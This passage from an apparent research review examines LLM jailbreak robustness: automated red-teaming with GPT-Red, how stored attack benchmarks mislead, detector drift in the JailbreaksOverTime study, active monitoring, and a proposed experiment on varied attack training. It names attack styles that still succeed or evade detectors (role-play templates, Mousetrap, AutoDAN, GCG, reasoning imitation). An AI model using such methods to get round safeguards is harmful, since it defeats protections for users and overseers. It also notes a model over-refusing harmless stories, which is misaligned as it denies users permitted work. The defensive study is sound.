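The human-written attacks are better evidence of generalization, since GPT-Red's tendencies didn't influence them. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks written by players of an online game. But the competition entrants wrote their attacks in 2025 and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. Human red teamers had also rarely succeeded against GPT-5.1 in the competition's scenarios, so there may have been few weaknesses left to fix.

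Stored attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. JailbreakBench's stored PAIR prompts had a 0% success rate against the model from *CHASE*, yet the model refused only 11% of the prompts that PAIR wrote while attacking it. The two tests used different judges, but that can't plausibly explain the whole difference. People would have to attack GPT-5.6 directly before anyone could conclude that it resists human attackers in general.

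It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because OpenAI changed many other things between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 and had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues varied only the attacker. One defending model trained against a fixed attacker, another against a fixed attacker that could query it, and a third against an attacker that learned through self-play. The third became the most robust to withheld direct prompt injections. This supports training the attacker, but it does not separate the effect of variety from that of strength, since a trained attacker writes stronger attacks as well as different ones. The experiment also included no model trained on templates. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models, so independent replication would be valuable.

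The other reason for seeking new attacks is that even a single new style can be useful to know about. The best example is imitation of the target's reasoning, which OpenAI presents as GPT-Red's discovery. OpenAI benefited from knowing about this style, whether or not GPT-Red's other attacks were varied.

### Detectors and changing attacks

Real attacks keep changing after a developer finishes training a model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects a detector, a separate model that screens prompts before the target answers them. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

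Retraining the detector every week restored most of its lost ability to catch jailbreaks. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the original detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained one caught 99.7%. The retrained detector did equally well whether people labelled the new prompts or it labelled them itself. Its own labels were good enough because the attacks changed slowly and it was already accurate after training on a month of human-labelled data. When Piet and colleagues provided only one week of human labels and allowed 0.3% false alarms, the self-labelling detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on human labels.

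These attacks were less varied than one would expect from their number. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers used the votes to simulate which templates people would have chosen each day, then inserted harmful requests into them. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a detector works as some templates become less popular and others replace them.

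Retraining didn't prepare the detector for a different kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, neither of which was in the dataset. It caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers and 14% of the GCG prompts that did.

A second system, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer and replaces the request in it with ten other harmful requests. If the studio scene had made a model say "purple", the system would try the same scene with other forbidden words. When several requests succeed, it flags the scene as a jailbreak, even if the scene resembles nothing in the training data.

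Active monitoring relies on the attack working like a template, in which one request can be replaced with another. It would have trouble with a free-form question about mixing red and blue paint, which has no separate request to replace. Piet and colleagues found that it missed jailbreaks written for a single request. Developers would need another method to catch those, and a collection of free-form attacks could help them test that method.

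### Old attacks that still work

Piet and colleagues chose to study reusable, human-written jailbreaks. They believe most real attackers use these, because anyone can copy one and add a request, while tailored attacks take more work. On this view, a developer should worry first about a few well-known attacks that still succeed, even if they are very similar.

Some evidence suggests that such attacks remain a problem. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their model to refuse so many fictional framings that it turned down harmless stories, yet old handwritten role-play templates still succeeded in 27.8% of attempts. In OpenRT's tests, Mousetrap succeeded against GPT-5.2 on nearly every goal with very similar prompts.

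Fixing an old attack may deserve priority over fixing a new one. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model each day, of which 900 use an old template that works 28% of the time and ten use a new attack that always works. Fixing the template would prevent 252 harmful answers a day, while fixing the new attack would prevent ten. The new attack should still come first if the ten attempts that use it are requests for help with a biological weapon and the 900 that use the template are requests for insults.

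The calculation also assumes that the 900 people give up once their template stops working. On the website that Piet and colleagues studied, new templates kept overtaking old ones in popularity. In most cases, a developer should therefore fix the known attacks first, since they take little effort to test and anyone can use them, but should expect to keep searching for new ones.

### Training on matched sets of attacks

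To find out whether variety makes a model safer, researchers could train copies of the same model on sets of attacks that differ in only two respects, how many strategies they contain and how the prompts were written:

| | Two strategies | Twenty strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 2,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
| Free-form prompts | 2,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts |

A fifth copy would train on 2,000 plain harmful requests, because the *AttentionSwitch* results suggest that these might work just as well. All five sets should cover the same goals and come with the same kind of refusals. The four sets of attacks should succeed equally often against the original model, so that variety isn't confused with strength. Every copy would receive the same harmless prompts, including role plays and questions from personas. A further set could include unpublished strategies among its twenty, to test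 the value of novelty.

The test attacks must use strategies that were absent from every copy's training data. This is hard to guarantee with an ordinary model, whose safety training probably included many published jailbreaks. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with safety classifiers in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own classifiers on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and deception, and used a judge model to check for leaks. The classifiers caught only 39% of the withheld failures on average, or 45% when combined with detectors for unfamiliar text. Researchers comparing attacks could likewise start from a model without safety training and keep some strategies out of every training set.

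Researchers would need to withhold perhaps twenty attack strategies from training, since a thousand prompts based on a single strategy would only test whether the training covers that one. They should use stored prompts and also have attacker models and people attack each copy of the model directly, without telling the people which copy they are attacking. They should also compare the copies at equal rates of refusing harmless prompts, because otherwise the copy that refuses the most could score best without being any better at recognizing attacks.

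If the copies trained on twenty strategies resisted the withheld ones better, varied training data would be worth collecting. If training on free-form prompts worked better than training on templates with the same number of strategies, the way the prompts are written would matter too. If plain harmful requests worked as well as either, developers would still need new attacks to find failures, but would have little reason to collect thousands of them for training.
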